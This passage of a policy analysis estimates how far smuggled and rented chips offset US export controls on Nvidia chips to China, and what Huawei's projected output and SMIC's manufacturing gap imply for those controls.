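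ChinaTalk argues that controls on the newest chips are ineffective because Chinese developers can rent those chips. The counterfactual calculation gives this considerable support. If China would have bought 2.3 million H100e from Nvidia without the controls but legally received only 224,000, the shortfall was about 2.1 million. Smuggled chips replaced 22 to 32% of that, and rented compute could have replaced another 49%, for a total of 71 to 81%.

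This is the most the median estimates can support, because it treats all renting as a response to the controls. The medians are also very uncertain. Smuggling and renting together would have replaced only about 43% of the shortfall at the low ends of their intervals, and more than all of it at the high ends.

Smuggled and rented chips are less dependable than chips bought openly, though that may not matter much to a company that needs to train a model this year.

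### What chip counts can settle

The estimates settle some of these disputes fairly well. Chinese production is too small to replace unrestricted purchases from Nvidia, and legal buyers got much less arithmetic performance for their money under the controls. Neither conclusion depends on the exact amount of smuggling. Records of diverted servers and cloud customers could also largely show how far smuggling and renting have offset the controls, because the chips involved already exist.

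Counts for 2025 or 2026 cannot show whether the controls will eventually strengthen Huawei. The controls also restrict the machines that Chinese factories need. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, and expects a gap of that size to last through 2030. That gap would limit Huawei even if it had the whole Chinese market to itself.

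Huawei's output in 2028 will help test Nvidia's argument. Epoch AI projects about 1 million H100e from chips with Chinese-made memory. If output is close to that, Nvidia will have lost most of a large market without Huawei coming near Nvidia's total compute. Output several times higher would support the argument much more strongly, but analysts would still have to work out how much of the growth came from US controls and how much from Beijing's decision to keep Nvidia's chips out.
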